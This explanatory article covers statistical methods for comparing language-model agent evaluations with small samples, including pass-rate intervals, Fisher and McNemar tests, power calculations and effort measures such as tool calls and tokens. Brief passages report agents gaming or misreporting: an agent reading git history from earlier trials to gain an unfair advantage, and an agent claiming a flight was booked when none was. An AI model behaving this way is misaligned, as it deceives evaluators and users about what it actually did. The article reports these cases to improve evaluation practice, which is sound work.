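# Pass rates and efficiency measures in small-sample evaluations of language-model agents

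## What an agent evaluation records

An agent evaluation tests an AI agent, a language model running inside software that lets it use tools such as a file editor, a search engine or a command line. The evaluator gives the agent tasks with stated success criteria, lets it work through several rounds of tool use, and scores the result. Developers run these tests to decide whether to adopt a new model, a reworded prompt or an extra instruction file. They usually compare how often two versions of the agent succeed, and sometimes also how much effort each one uses.

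Many of these comparisons are small. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to show in a small sample. A mature agent may need a larger and harder test set because the remaining effects are smaller. With twenty trials, each trial is worth five percentage points of the pass rate, so a change that lowers the agent's true pass rate by three points reduces the number of passes by less than one on average. Measuring tool calls, tokens or seconds seems to offer a way around this, since each trial then yields a quantity rather than only a pass or fail.

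### From a trial to a verdict

A trial is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Anthropic and Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, both use this term. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call it a run in *CliniCARE-Bench*, a test of agents that audit hospital records. A condition is one of the set-ups being compared, such as the agent with an instruction file or the agent without it. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, controls what it sees and stops the trial. A score depends on both the model and the harness, so an evaluator who updates the harness between two conditions cannot tell whether a difference in scores came from the update or from the change they meant to test.

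Each trial should begin from a clean environment. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history (the record of past file changes) from earlier trials. Leftover data like this, or a shared memory shortage, also makes trials succeed or fail together. Twenty trials that fail together for one reason provide far less information than twenty independent ones.

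A grader scores a trial. It may be a program that runs tests, a second language model with a written rubric, or a person. Where possible, it should check the final state of the environment rather than the agent's account of it, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. If a task has several graders, the evaluator either requires all of them to pass the trial or weights their scores and sets a threshold. The pass rate is the share of trials that pass.

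A trace is the full record of a trial, including its messages, tool calls and results. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* includes a short example in which a user asks for Alphabet's share price. Two seconds later, the agent calls a financial search tool, which returns $185.35, and three seconds after that, the agent gives the user this price. The first call to the model used 520 input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 80 output tokens, and the second used 600 and 44. The whole exchange cost $0.00078.

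A program can grade this trial from the answer alone. If $185.35 is correct, the trial scores 1, and it would still have scored 1 if the agent had searched six times, or had looked up the wrong company first and then corrected itself. Comparing pass-or-fail scores leaves out everything else in the trace, but an evaluator who kept the logs can go back to it. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for each trial. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists its contents: messages, events, scores, token usage, total time, working time, number of turns, errors that led to a retry, and any limit that halted the trial.

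A pass/fail result also doesn't always reflect the agent's ability. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…. The score was 95% after Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less constrained harness. Limits can also affect results. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a trial that reaches its limit on time, tokens or turns is still scored, nearly always as "incorrect". Using more time, tokens or turns therefore lowers an agent's pass rate when the limit is tight but doesn't affect it when the limit is generous.

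### Counting effort

A tool call is one request by the model to use a tool. A step, or turn, is one call to the model that produces a message. The two counts differ because a message can contain several tool calls, which the harness may run at the same time or one after another, as Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* explains. An agent that requests six file reads in one message makes six tool calls in one step. Conventions for counting steps also differ. The Alphabet trace contains one tool call and two model calls, but Harbor counts three steps because it also counts the user's message as a step.

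Evaluations need a rule for counting retries. UK AISI records a turn once, after any failed requests to the model provider have resolved, so a network fault adds no turns. When a tool returns an error and the agent tries again, the retry is a second tool call, and *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists such retries separately from the total. Tool-call counts can also be incomplete. Chatrath and colleagues point out that some agents reach the tools through a command line or code, and the harness doesn't record those uses as tool calls.

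The two main kinds of tokens are input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. Output includes the reasoning tokens that a model produces before its answer. Input is harder to interpret because the harness typically sends the conversation so far with every new step. If a conversation starts at 1,000 tokens and each step adds another 1,000, the model reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty, so doubling the steps almost quadruples the input. Evaluators can avoid this by counting only output, which Inspect offers as an option for its token limits.

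Providers also keep recently processed input in a cache and charge less for reading it again. Chatrath and colleagues subtract these cached tokens and use the remaining input plus output to approximate the computing that the evaluator bought. If a provider does not report its cache reads, they cannot be subtracted and the figure is too high.

In the simplest case, a trial with x input tokens and y output tokens costs p_in·x + p_out·y, where p_in and p_out are the prices per token. Inspect uses four prices, adding separate ones for cache writes and cache reads. In UK AISI's example price file, one model's fresh input costs $2.00 per million tokens and its cached input costs $0.10. Two trials with identical traces can therefore differ in cost if the opening text was already cached for only one of them. Prices also change over time, so the toolkit behind *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark suite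 for scientific agents, computes every cost from one frozen price list and ignores discounts for slower service.

Latency is the elapsed time of a trial, which was five seconds in the Alphabet trace. It includes the time the model spends writing, the time tools spend running and any waiting, which can take much longer than the rest. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, Inspect by default pauses for 3 seconds before first retrying a failed model request, and the wait reaches 25 minutes by the tenth request. Inspect therefore also reports working time, which is clock time minus time spent on failed requests, waiting for shared resources or waiting for human approval. Working time can be an undercount because some background work continues during a wait and isn't counted.

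Latency can change differently from the other measures when agents work in parallel. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) notes that several agents working at once may finish sooner while using more tokens in total. It recommends reporting slow trials as well as the mean, because a few long tool delays can dominate latency. Slow trials are usually reported as the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 percent of trials finish. With twenty trials, this is the second-slowest time.

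Because of these differences in counting, Chatrath and colleagues do not compare turns, tool calls, tokens or cost across harness families without qualification, and they treat each as "an index of effort rather than of efficiency". Comparing two conditions on the same harness and provider avoids most of these problems, but caching and waiting times can still differ by chance.

### Spread, uncertainty and power

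The standard deviation describes how far single trials typically lie from their mean. Three trials with 8, 12 and 16 tool calls have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, here one third, which lets readers compare the spread of calls with the spread of seconds or dollars.

The standard error measures how much the mean would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials. For a pass rate p over n independent trials, it is √(p(1−p)/n). An agent that passes 50 of 100 trials has a pass rate of 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

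A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about 40% to 60%. If evaluators repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true pass rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. Its formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which requires a large number of questions. Twenty is a small number for this purpose, especially when nearly every trial passes.

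The standard error of a difference between two conditions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions did not differ. An evaluator who reports a difference whenever the p-value falls below 0.05 will be wrong in roughly one of twenty comparisons between identical conditions. A p-value above 0.05 does not establish that the conditions are equal, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

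The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. A test with 80 percent power to detect a ten-point drop misses such a drop one time in five. A design's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference it detects with 80 percent power. An evaluator can calculate this before running any trials.

### Twenty repeats or twenty tasks

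A result of 16 out of 20 can come from twenty attempts at one task or from one attempt at each of twenty tasks. An evaluator who repeats one task learns how reliably the agent does that task, but almost nothing about how it does on others. Trying twenty tasks once each shows how the agent does on tasks of that sort, but the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent always fails a task it failed or was unlucky once.

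Miller treats the tasks as a random draw from a large pool and splits the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a score into two parts. Var(x) comes from some tasks being harder than others, and E[σ²] comes from the agent doing better or worse on the same task from one attempt to the next. With n tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n, so more attempts per task reduce only the second part.

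In his worked case, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the pool, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. One attempt at each of twenty tasks then estimates performance on the pool with a standard error of about 11 points, while twenty attempts at one randomly chosen task give a standard error of about 30 points. An analyst who treats those repeated attempts as twenty independent draws from the pool will report a standard error that is far too small.

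*New Report*, a summary by the US standards institute NIST of its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. Benchmarks with the same average score can also differ in their variance within and between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Their answers to any one table problem were more consistent than their answers to any one logic question, but the table problems differed more from one another.

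Repeating one task helps when comparing two conditions because the difficulty stays the same. An evaluator with twenty tasks can get much of this advantage from a paired comparison, which means running the same tasks under both conditions and subtracting the scores task by task. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two sets of scores, which is large when the same tasks are hard under both conditions. If the scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Repeats can support the claim that an instruction file changes how the agent does the repeated task, while a varied set of tasks can extend that claim to similar tasks.

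### Three senses of harm

"The change made the agent worse" can mean three things.

A success harm is a change that lowers the agent's true pass rate, which is the proportion of trials it would pass over an unlimited number of trials. For example, an instruction file might name an outdated test command, causing the agent to submit broken code more often. A lower pass count in one small test is evidence of a lower true rate, but not proof.

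An efficiency harm is a change that makes the agent use more effort for the same result. For example, if the file tells the agent to reread the whole manual before every edit, and the agent produces the same fixes with twice as many tool calls, that is an efficiency harm. If the rereading prevented mistakes and raised the pass rate, the extra calls would instead be a trade-off for better results.

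A harmful action is an act in a trial that breaks a rule or damages something, whether or not the agent passes the task. In the tests by Chatrath and colleagues, an agent could return the correct verdict while violating the clinicians' rubric, for example by inferring a clinical event from an administrative code alone. When the researchers gave credit only for correct verdicts without such violations, the accuracy of the 16 systems they tested fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking changed. A language model judged the violations, so its errors affect the exact figures. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation*, from ICLR Blogposts, describes a score for agents in general, Completion under Policy, that likewise gives no credit for a completed task if the agent broke a policy along the way.

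### An invented example

In an invented example, a team writes an instruction file, a set of project rules that the harness shows to the agent at the start of each trial. The team runs twenty trials without the file and twenty with it, and changes nothing else.

| Condition | Passed | Mean tool calls | Standard deviation of tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the file | 18 of 20 | 12.0 | 4 |
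| With the file | 17 of 20 | 15.6 | 4 |

With the file, the pass rate is five points lower, a difference of one trial. The agent also makes 3.6 more tool calls on average, an increase of 30 percent. The table doesn't show whether the team repeated one task or tried twenty, or what the agent did with the extra calls. Has the file harmed the agent, and if so, in which of the three senses?

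## Probability theory on comparing pass rates from twenty trials

The invented team recorded 18 passes in twenty trials without the instruction file and 17 with it. These counts are consistent with a harmless file, but also with one that lowers the agent's true pass rate by twenty percentage points. The range is this wide because a pass rate measured over twenty trials can vary considerably by chance.

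### The standard error of a difference

If an agent passes each trial with probability p, and a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average score is p. A pass lies 1−p above that average and a fail lies p below it, so the variance of one trial is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). Variances of independent trials add, so the total score over n trials has variance np(1−p). The pass rate is the total divided by n, so its variance is np(1−p)/n² = p(1−p)/n, and its standard error is the square root of that.

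If an agent passes 80 percent of the time, its pass rate over twenty trials has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points. When two conditions both have pass rates near 80 percent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.008 + 0.008), or 12.6 points, and the 95% interval extends about 25 points either side of the observed difference. Each trial accounts for 5 points, so the conditions would have to differ by about five passes before the interval excluded zero.

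The team's conditions had standard errors of 6.7 and 8.0 points, which combine to 10.4 points for the difference between them. The observed change was a 5-point drop, so the interval runs from a 25-point drop to a 15-point gain.

### Fisher's exact test

The interval above assumes that a difference in pass rates follows a normal curve. Fisher's exact test avoids this assumption by counting arrangements of passes and failures. Suppose one condition passes 20 of 20 trials and the other passes 16 of 20, giving four failures in forty trials. If the conditions do not differ, all 91,390 ways of placing those failures among the trials are equally likely. In 4,845 of them, or 5.3 percent, all four failures fall in the second condition. The two-sided p-value also counts the equally likely case where all four fall in the first condition, so it is about 0.11, which is not significant at the usual 0.05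 threshold. If the second condition had passed 15 trials instead of 16, the p-value would be about 0.047.

Two of the team's five failures were on one side of the comparison and three were on the other. This is the most even split possible, so the p-value is 1.

For other results with twenty trials per condition, the table gives the highest number of passes in the worse condition that still produces a p-value below 0.05.

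| Passes in the better condition | Passes in the worse condition | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0.047 |
| 19 | 13 | 0.044 |
| 18 | 11 | 0.031 |
| 17 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 16 | 9 | 0.048 |

Starting from 18 passes, the team would have had to see 11 or fewer with the file before Fisher's test reported a difference.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the test is also more conservative than its threshold suggests. If both conditions truly pass 90 percent of trials, it gives a false positive in only about 1 percent of experiments of this size, well under the nominal 5 percent. As a result, it often misses real harm. A true drop from 90 to 70 percent reaches significance about one time in four, and a drop from 90 to 85 percent about 3 percent of the time. For the test to have 80 percent power, the true pass rate with the file would have to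 fall from 90 to about 47 percent.

### How many trials a given drop requires

A difference counts as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80 percent of experiments to clear that line, the true difference δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so δ has to equal 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of trials per condition gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / δ²

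For a drop from 80 to 75 percent, the sum in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1875 and δ² is 0.0025, so n is about 1,090 trials per condition. Detecting a drop from 80 to 60 percent takes about 80 trials per condition, and detecting the drop the team observed, from 90 to 85 percent, would take about 680. Because the formula divides by δ², halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

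The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect when n is fixed. With twenty trials per condition and a starting rate of 80 percent, the other rate must be about 40 percent or lower for the difference to be detectable. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of whether emotional framing changes models' decisions, reported a minimum detectable effect of about 44 percentage points with twenty replicates per condition (the formula it prints gives about 42). It could look for small effects only by pooling more than 14,000 results. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tested whether computer-use agents leak private information, could detect differences as small as 17.2 points with 50 trials per condition and 11.7 points with 117.

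Published sample sizes are sometimes calculated for an easier comparison. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after a change, gives about 100 trials per scenario for detecting a ten-point drop with 90 percent power. That is about right for a fall from 90 to 80 percent if the evaluator already knows the old rate exactly. If both rates have to be estimated from new trials, detecting the same drop with the same power takes more than 200 trials in each condition.

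### Intervals that work at this size

Bowyer and colleagues argue against using intervals based on the central limit theorem, such as Miller's, for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. One of their examples is a benchmark of twenty tool-use questions from LangChain, a company that makes agent software, in which the agent spells words using 26 tools that each type one letter. On this benchmark, some intervals calculated this way for the models' accuracy extended past 100 percent, and others had zero width because a model had got every question right or every question wrong.

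With twenty trials, the 95% interval extends above 100 percent when the agent passes 17, 18 or 19. At 20 of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent. An agent with a true rate of 95 percent scores 20 of 20 in 36 percent of experiments, and the interval misses the true rate each time. The 95% interval therefore contains this agent's true rate in at most 64 percent of experiments.

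Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Normal intervals did so less often than they should at every size tested (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did badly. It resamples the observed results thousands of times, so it cannot produce a failure from a sample that contains none.

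Two better alternatives are the Wilson interval and the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. The Wilson interval includes every candidate pass rate that is compatible with the data, using the standard error implied by that candidate rate. A candidate rate of 90 percent has a positive standard error even when the agent passed 20 of 20 trials, so the interval never shrinks to a single point. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. It guarantees at least 95 percent coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

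A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the true pass rate before any trials. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the distribution after s passes in N trials is Beta(1+s, 1+N−s), and the interval covers its middle 95 percent.

| Method | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69 to 101% | 77 to 103% | 100 to 100% |
| Wilson | 64 to 95% | 70 to 97% | 84 to 100% |
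| Exact | 62 to 97% | 68 to 99% | 83 to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 64 to 95% | 70 to 97% | 84 to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate and Bayesian intervals for a difference between rates. A Bayesian analysis also gives the probability that one condition is better. With the team's counts and a uniform prior, the probability that the file lowered the true pass rate is about 67 percent. This answers the team's question more directly than a p-value of 1, but it is weak evidence, since the probability would be 50 percent with no data. It also depends on the prior. A team that knows most instruction files hardly change the pass rate should put less probability on a large drop.

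Better interval methods make the error bars more accurate but add no information. Newcombe's method, which builds an interval for a difference from two Wilson intervals, gives a range from a 27-point drop to a 17-point gain for the team's result, slightly wider than the normal interval.

### "No significant difference" is not "no harm"

A report that the file "made no significant difference to the pass rate" would be true but largely uninformative, because an experiment of this size usually misses even a 20-point drop. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises evaluators to write down, before running anything, the smallest change that would alter their decision, and to give no verdict if the experiment cannot detect a change that small. Calculating power afterwards from the observed difference doesn't help, because a small observed difference always produces low power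 and the calculation only restates the p-value. Bhardwaj's software applies a similar idea by including "inconclusive" as a third verdict alongside pass and fail.

A team that wants to claim the file is harmless needs a non-inferiority test. An ordinary test starts from the assumption of no difference, but this one starts from the assumption that the new condition is worse by at least some margin, which the data must then rule out. The evaluator must choose the margin before seeing the results, as the largest loss acceptable in practice. The claim succeeds if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above the negative of that margin.

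The team's interval extends to a 27-point drop, so the team could claim non-inferiority only with a margin of more than 27 points. Even if both conditions had passed all 20 trials, Newcombe's interval would have extended to a 16-point drop, still too large for a useful claim. If both conditions truly pass 90 percent of trials, the team would need about 565 trials per condition to have an 80 percent chance of establishing non-inferiority within 5 points.

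*CoVeR* (2026) is an example of a successful test. It compared a full-budget retrieval agent with one that used a lower-budget method to decide when to have its answers verified. The margin was set at 2 points before the full run, and on 2,911 questions the lower end of the interval for the difference between them stayed above −2 points. One of the three pooled datasets showed almost no variation, which made the interval narrower than it would have been with the other two alone.

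An equivalence test requires the confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the margin. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used such a test to compare two versions of a language-model system on 40 tasks, with a margin of 10 points. One version scored about 10 points lower, and the equivalence p-values were 0.50 and 0.47, so the test did not establish equivalence. The interval still included a substantial disadvantage for that version.

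Claims of equivalence often don't state a numerical margin in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a model compressed to save memory performs as well as the original, and none had done so. Singh judged only whether the evidence was sufficient, and some of the claims may well be true.

### Pairing the tasks

Besides error bars from the central limit theorem, Miller recommends analysing differences task by task, clustering standard errors when questions are related, averaging several answers to each question, and calculating power in advance. These four practices are still useful in small evaluations, but each has limits at twenty tasks.

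If the team ran the same twenty tasks in both conditions, McNemar's test uses only the tasks that passed in one condition and failed in the other, because the rest don't show which condition is better. If the file makes no difference, each of these tasks is equally likely to have passed in either condition. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version of the test, which calculates probabilities directly from the binomial distribution.

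In the team's data, the file turned one more task from pass to fail than from fail to pass. The flips could be one against none, two against one or three against two, and the two-sided p-value is 1 in every case. A significant result needs at least six flips from pass to fail with none the other way (p = 0.031), since five give 0.0625. The team's passes would then fall from 18 to 12, whereas Fisher's test for unpaired results requires a fall to 11. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test for harm, which needs only five flips. When tasks flip in both directions, the difference must be larger. According to *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of coding agents, twenty flips must split at least 15 to 5 to be significant.

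Pairing helps less when results flip by luck more often. Kübler and colleagues compare a model with a compressed version of it, where each answers about half the questions correctly and they disagree on 10 percent of them. Treating the two scores as independent then overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. Pairing helps this much because the compressed model gives mostly the same answers as the original. An agent that takes many random steps can get different results far more often on repeated runs of the same task. In Miller's example, where the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two identical agents disagree on a third of the tasks. With twenty tasks, pairing then narrows the 95% interval for the difference only from about ±31 points to ±25.

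Pairing is valid only if the two conditions face the same task, with the same tool permissions, time limits and grading. In one of Jarmak's own experiments, one condition worked on a transformed copy of the code repository and the other on the original. She treated the planned pairing as invalid because the tasks differed, even though their names matched. Evaluators can use the Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which runs the exact McNemar test when there are fewer than 25 flips and also computes Wilson and exact intervals.

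### More runs per task

For n tasks with K runs of each task in each condition, Miller gives the minimum detectable effect as

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n]

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between runs of the same task under conditions A and B, and ω² measures how much the true effect of the change varies across tasks. As with a single pass rate, running each task more times shrinks only the σ² terms.

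In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He sets ω² to 1/9, but the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes gives 1/12, which would make the figures about 12.9 and 6.8 points.

With twenty tasks and ω² at 1/12, the minimum detectable effect is about 40 points for one run per task and 21 for ten. More runs can't bring it below 18, because the twenty tasks might happen to suit one condition. If the team only wants to know how the file affects these particular tasks, ω² drops out of the formula, and ten runs per task, or 400 trials across the two conditions, can detect about 11 points.

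On a large benchmark, luck in single attempts partly averages out within each run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80 percent power still takes nine full runs of each agent, given the median variation it measured between runs.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Miller advises against lowering it to get consistent results with less computation, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature. In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is certain to either pass or fail each question. This removes the random variation within questions but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce the variance between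 questions.

### Related tasks

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent. Twenty coding tasks from two repositories are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a repository may fail every task from it. Miller uses clustered standard errors, which include the product of the two scores' deviations from the mean for every pair of questions in the same group. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

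A simpler formula is useful for planning. If each source supplies m tasks and results from the same source have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m−1)ρ, called the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ from 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from 12 Python repositories, and found a median of about 0.034. At that value, twenty tasks spread evenly over four repositories would carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The correlation was much higher, about 0.74, for arithmetic problems made by changing the names and numbers in a template, so twenty problems spread evenly over four templates carry about as much information as five independent ones.

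Concentrating tasks in very few sources reduces precision more. Qiu found that 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories were about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random. An evaluator cannot correct for this afterwards using the same data, because one or two repositories give almost no information about how repositories differ. When Qiu computed 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories, the intervals based on two repositories contained the true score 53% of the time, and those based on one never did. Widening the ordinary interval using a value of ρ from earlier submissions restored coverage to 94% or 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered normal intervals failed in small samples, while a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group worked.

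### Stopping early

An evaluator can save trials by checking results as they arrive, but *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains that repeating a fixed-sample test and stopping at the first significant result inflates the rate of false alarms. Testing at five evenly spaced points with a 5 percent threshold raises that rate to about 14 percent.

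Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the evaluator check the results after every trial. The evaluator names two pass rates in advance, say 90 percent for an unharmed agent and 70 percent for a harmed one, and keeps a running ratio of the results' likelihood under the harmed rate to their likelihood under the unharmed rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 and each failure by 0.3/0.1. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power, the evaluator reports harm once the ratio exceeds 16 and no harm once it falls below 0.21. The test ends early if the first three trials are all failures or the first seven are all passes.

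By Wald's approximation, this takes about 12 trials on average, compared with 19 for a fixed-length test. Bhardwaj reports a larger saving of 78 percent in his own three test scenarios. The calculation assumes the evaluator already knows that the agent's normal pass rate is 90 percent. It also gives no guarantee about drops smaller than the one from 90 to 70 percent.

Other methods remain valid no matter when or why the evaluator stops. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how vision-language models read financial charts, uses one based on betting. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on the outcome of each new comparison. If the conditions do not differ, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The evaluator can therefore report a difference once the stake reaches 20.

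Two teams that run the same test may stop at different points by chance, which *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists as a risk to reproducibility. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, reports that the reduction in trials also depends on how hard the comparison is. If the harmed rate in the example above is 85 percent instead of 70, Wald's test needs 120 to 160 trials on average, while a fixed test would need about 250.

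## Statistical theory on when tool calls and latency are more sensitive

The invented team's pass counts, 18 and 17 out of 20, gave a p-value of 1, while the tool calls from the same forty trials gave a p-value of about 0.007. Tool calls measure how much work the agent did, so they are sensitive to a different kind of change than pass counts are. Evaluators often attribute such a contrast to the information that a pass/fail verdict discards. That explanation applies when the discarded information is about the quality of the result, such as how many of a task's checks the agent satisfied.

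### What a pass mark discards

Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, gave coding agents one fixed task and checked the repository for four results: a new branch, a patched file, an open pull request and a correct count of the files in a directory. An agent that achieved three of the four scored 75 percent. If passing required all four, that agent would score zero, the same as an agent that did nothing.

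To see how much this costs, suppose that the quality of a result follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the grader passes everything above a threshold z. A change to the agent then lowers average quality by a small amount δ. The mean score falls by δ, and its standard error is 1/√n. The pass rate p falls by φ(z)δ, where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at the threshold, and its standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing each fall by its standard error and squaring the ratio of the two results gives the efficiency of the verdict relative to the score:

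efficiency = φ(z)² / [p(1−p)]

| Pass rate | Efficiency of pass/fail | Scored trials equivalent to 20 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 12.7 |
| 90% | 34% | 6.8 |
| 95% | 22% | 4.5 |

The loss grows with the pass rate because fewer results then lie close enough to the threshold for a small change to move them across it. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, give a similar figure for a split at the median, which they say reduces power as much as discarding a third of the data.

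Larger effects follow the same pattern. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculated how many patients a medical trial needs for 90 percent power when the treatment raises a normally distributed score by one standard deviation. Comparing mean scores takes 21 patients per group. Comparing the shares of patients who score above a threshold takes 34 per group if the threshold is midway between the two means, and 200 if it is so high that only 6.7 percent of treated patients and 0.6 percent of the control group exceed it.

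Keeping even a few grades recovers much of the lost information. With the best cut-points, three grades retain about 81 percent of the information in a normal score and four retain about 88 percent. A third grade can also reveal when a language-model judge starts giving more extreme scores. If each score moves away from the pass mark without crossing it, no verdict changes. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) constructed 14 such shifts from a judge's scores on mathematics and science answers, and all 14 were visible with three grades.

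These calculations favour partial credit only if the score measures quality on a real scale. Senn (2003) points out in *Disappointing dichotomies* that "cured" and "not cured" may be the only meaningful categories in a trial of a drug against infection. The same can be true of a coding task when a half-finished fix is worth nothing to the user. Other pass marks are more arbitrary. *Reward Engine* (2026), a study of agents that learn from their own attempts, counts a score of 80 as success on one benchmark and 75 on another, and reports the mean score alongside the pass rate. On the second benchmark, a rise from 74 to 76 turns a failure into a success, but a rise from 76 to 99 leaves the pass rate unchanged.

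Partial credit can also be harder to grade consistently. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research reports written by agents, agreement between human graders and language-model judges was about 20 points higher with two grades than with three. Part of that gap exists because graders agree by chance more often when they have fewer options. At a 50 percent pass rate, a partial-credit score loses its advantage over pass/fail verdicts if the judge's errors add more than 57 percent to the score's variance and don't affect the verdicts. At a 90 percent pass rate, the errors would have to add about 190 percent.

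A binary measure can have more power than a graded one when the graded scores are more reliable at one end of the scale than at the other. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation*, a study of a psychiatric rating scale, found this in simulated ratings when the binary split was well placed. *TRUEBench* (2025), a benchmark of office tasks, found that partial credit made its ranking of models agree less with those of three other benchmarks. Agreement between rankings is weak evidence about power to detect a change, but this result is a reason to check what the partial credit rewards.

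### Why tool calls are a different measure

The efficiency formula compares two ways of recording the same quality. It does not apply to tool calls, because a grader does not decide whether an answer passes by comparing the number of calls with a threshold. A change can double the number of calls and leave every answer correct, or make answers wrong without adding a call. In *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026), which tests methods for repairing the documentation that agents read before calling tools, 54 percent of wrong answers came from sessions with no rejected call, refusal or retry. In these sessions, the agent made an ordinary-looking call, misread what the returned number meant and reported it.

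Bhardwaj combines the two arguments. His software turns each trace into a "behavioral fingerprint" of 14 numbers, which cover features such as the tools used, the trace's length and its cost. It then compares the average fingerprints of two conditions with Hotelling's T² test, a version of the t-test for several measures at once. He reports 86 percent power for this test and 0 percent for pass/fail testing. However, the pass rate stayed at 100 percent throughout, so the pass/fail test had no drop to detect. He left experiments with deliberately damaged agents for a later version of the paper.

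Bhardwaj also offers a proof that the fingerprint needs no more trials than the pass rate to detect a drop in correctness. The proof assumes that the pass rate is one component of the fingerprint, but his definition doesn't include it. The test may well be good at detecting changes in an agent's behavior, but his results don't establish that it detects drops in correctness.

### How large a difference twenty trials can detect

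The standardised effect is the difference between conditions divided by the standard deviation of single trials. The team's tool calls rose by 3.6 with a standard deviation of 4, a standardised effect of 0.9. The pass rate fell by 0.05, and single pass/fail results at these rates have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the standardised effect is only 0.15. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a true drop from 90 to 85 percent takes about 680 trials per condition, while detecting a true rise of 3.6 calls takes about 20.

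For a standardised effect d, the number of trials per condition is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

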